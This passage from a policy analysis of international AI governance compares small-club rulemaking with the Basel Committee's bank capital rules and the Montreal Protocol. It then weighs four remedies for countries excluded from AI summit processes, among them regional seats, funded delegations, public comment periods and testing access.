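Finally, the two tracks do nothing to make the United States and China agree. Several of the same authors worked on the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, which proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together. It projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, which a group of countries could afford but most could not afford alone. If the plan worked, the other members of Track 1 would have something to bargain with.

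### Bank regulation: the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee is the best precedent for a small group whose rules spread. Central bank governors from the Group of Ten, a set of rich economies, created it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of a German bank caused losses abroad. Its texts, like those of the AI summits, have no legal force, but its members then write them into their own law. *Confounding Ockham's Razor*, Chaffee's review of a book by Chris Brummer, describes a broader shift in economic regulation from global cooperation to small strategic alliances.

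In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed between themselves how much capital (money from shareholders and similar funds that can absorb losses) a bank should hold. Their deal pushed Japan and the other countries on the Basel Committee to settle. In July 1988 the committee's 12 countries agreed to require banks to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992.

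More than 100 countries eventually adopted the standard, although most had no vote on it. They had reason to adopt it because regulators in New York or London could refuse a licence to a foreign bank if they thought its home country supervised it badly. From 1999, the IMF and the World Bank also assessed countries against the committee's principles.

The 1988 rules also show how a group can favour its own members. Banks needed no capital to back loans to the governments of OECD countries, but had to hold the full 8 per cent against foreign-currency loans to most other governments, however sound their finances were. This tended to make borrowing more expensive for those governments, which had no part in writing the rules. The committee replaced the distinction with credit ratings in 2004.

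In 2009, after the financial crisis and under pressure from the G20, the Basel Committee grew from 13 members to 27, adding Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey, among others. The smaller, expert group had written the rules that were in force when banks in its own member countries failed. In December 2010 the enlarged committee published much stricter rules, which raised the requirement for the best-quality capital from 2 to 7 per cent, including a buffer. Doubling the membership evidently did not prevent a tough agreement, although the crisis had made every regulator more willing to accept one.

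The G7's Hiroshima code is now at roughly the stage Basel had reached before 2009. Members of the code's Friends Group can follow it but cannot vote on it. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the group as an example of a restricted body that opened itself to like-minded outsiders.

The comparison with the Basel Committee on bank regulation fails in three ways. Regulators can calculate a bank's capital from its accounts, but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Countries outside the committee had a reason to follow its rules because their banks wanted licences in members' financial centres, whereas most countries have no frontier developer that needs permission to operate abroad. Finally, the committee in 1988 included Japan, home to many of the world's largest banks, while a G7 group on AI does not include China, which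 has some of the leading AI developers.

The Basel Committee also took 21 years to give large developing countries a vote on rules they were already expected to follow. AI is developing far too quickly for a similar delay.

### The ozone layer: the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It was a UN treaty open to every state, so it is an example of widening participation rather than a closed club. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed on the first day. China and India did not, and both could have undone much of the benefit by making CFCs for their growing populations.

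Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay their obligations by ten years. China and India wanted money as well, because they would have to pay for substitutes that Western companies had developed. In London in June 1990, governments agreed to create a fund to cover the extra cost of switching. It started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if the two countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

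Developing countries also share control of the fund. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and if the committee votes, a decision needs a majority of those seven members and a majority of the other seven. By September 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. Rich countries stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040.

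The treaty was generous, but it also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Falkner reports a widely held view that these restrictions secured compliance and drew in almost every country. He adds that no government challenged them under world trade rules, largely because all the major economies had accepted the treaty. But when the EU tried to make foreign airlines join its carbon market, the United States, China and India fought it. A European penalty on models from countries outside an AI agreement would probably meet the same response.

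Research on climate clubs supports paying states to join. In the simulations in *Side payments*, one or two large emitters could start a club and pay others to join until it covered a substantial share of emissions, if the global benefits of cutting emissions were at least about three times the cost. The payments came to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the UN's proposed AI fund is $3 billion in total.

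AI differs from CFCs in ways that make the Montreal model hard to copy. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the treaty's success to its clear scope, since it listed the chemicals that countries had to give up. Manufacturers could sell substitutes, and the fund could calculate what it cost a refrigerator factory to convert. A country without a frontier AI developer would have no conversion costs for a fund to cover, while a country with one would want compensation for losing a technology it sees as vital to its economy and military.

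Delayed deadlines are also riskier for AI than for CFCs. Ozone damage builds up gradually, so the world could tolerate another ten years of CFCs from countries that used few of them. A single dangerous AI model released during a grace period could do its damage at once. Extra time makes sense for setting up a regulator or an incident-reporting system, but not for testing models.

Bargaining power is perhaps the largest difference. China and India won money and more time because the treaty would have failed without them. Only China has that position on frontier AI today, so other developing countries cannot expect the same terms just by staying out.

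### Four remedies for unequal participation

A small group and a universal forum can work together. Falkner's most hopeful model is a club of major powers with formal links to the UN process. Velasco and colleagues want regular contact between the summits and the UN, and the South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) calls for summit results to feed into the UN's panel and dialogue. Such links give outsiders a place to object, but they would still need a way to change the group's text.

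| Remedy | Closest precedent | What outsiders would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional seats | The African Union's seat in the G20 | A voice in drafting | Agreeing a position for a whole region |
| Funded delegations | UN climate talks | The means to attend | Expertise costs more than travel |
| Published drafts and comment periods | Basel consultations | Time to propose changes | Companies have the most staff to reply |
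| Testing access in return for adherence | Benefits for members of the Montreal Protocol | Evidence about models | Companies and the US government control access |

**Regional seats** would fix the most obvious gap in Track 1 without adding dozens of members. The African Union joined the G20 in 2023, and its commission has already endorsed the Paris summit statement. Its delegates would need a mandate from 55 governments, which is slow, but the EU manages something similar with 27. Latin America has no regional body with comparable authority, so its countries might have to rotate a seat.

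**Funded delegations** are cheaper. UN climate talks have a trust fund that helps delegates from poorer countries to attend. For the AI summits, *The AI Action Summit and beyond*, written a month before the Paris meeting, recommended travel grants, early invitations and remote participation, mainly for campaigners and academics. It also proposed working groups with clear rules for joining and a balance of regions. Governments could benefit from the same help, but funding two or three technical advisers for a whole year would do more, because delegates need to judge whether a proposed risk threshold makes sense.

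A host could **publish drafts for comment** without anyone else's permission. The Basel Committee published three consultation papers between 1999 and 2003 before finishing its second set of capital rules. The European Commission gave outsiders one week to comment on the Hiroshima principles. Allowing several weeks, with translations and a published explanation of which proposals the drafters rejected, would be a large improvement. Big companies would send the longest replies, as big banks did to the Basel Committee, so the drafters would have to ask some governments directly for their views.

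Switzerland could hold a comment period before the Geneva summit in June 2027. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, Swiss officials told campaigners in 2026 that the summit's format and scope were still open and that they were working out how to make it inclusive. Hickok and colleagues write that at New Delhi the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted". A comment period would not fully solve that problem, but it would leave a public record of what people had asked for.

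**Testing access in return for adherence** is closest to the Montreal bargain, and is probably the most valuable offer for many developing countries. A government that adopted common safety rules would get training, testing tools and supervised access to frontier models. Some of this is easy to provide, since Britain's AI Security Institute already gives away its testing software. Access to the models is much harder to promise. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports that researchers told British MPs in July 2026 that even close allies of the United States cannot count on such access.

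Under this bargain, the group could withhold training or tools from a country that refuses to sign, which may give it a reason to change its mind. But the group should still share any warning that a model can help to make a weapon, because withholding it would endanger that country's people and its neighbours, including those that had signed.
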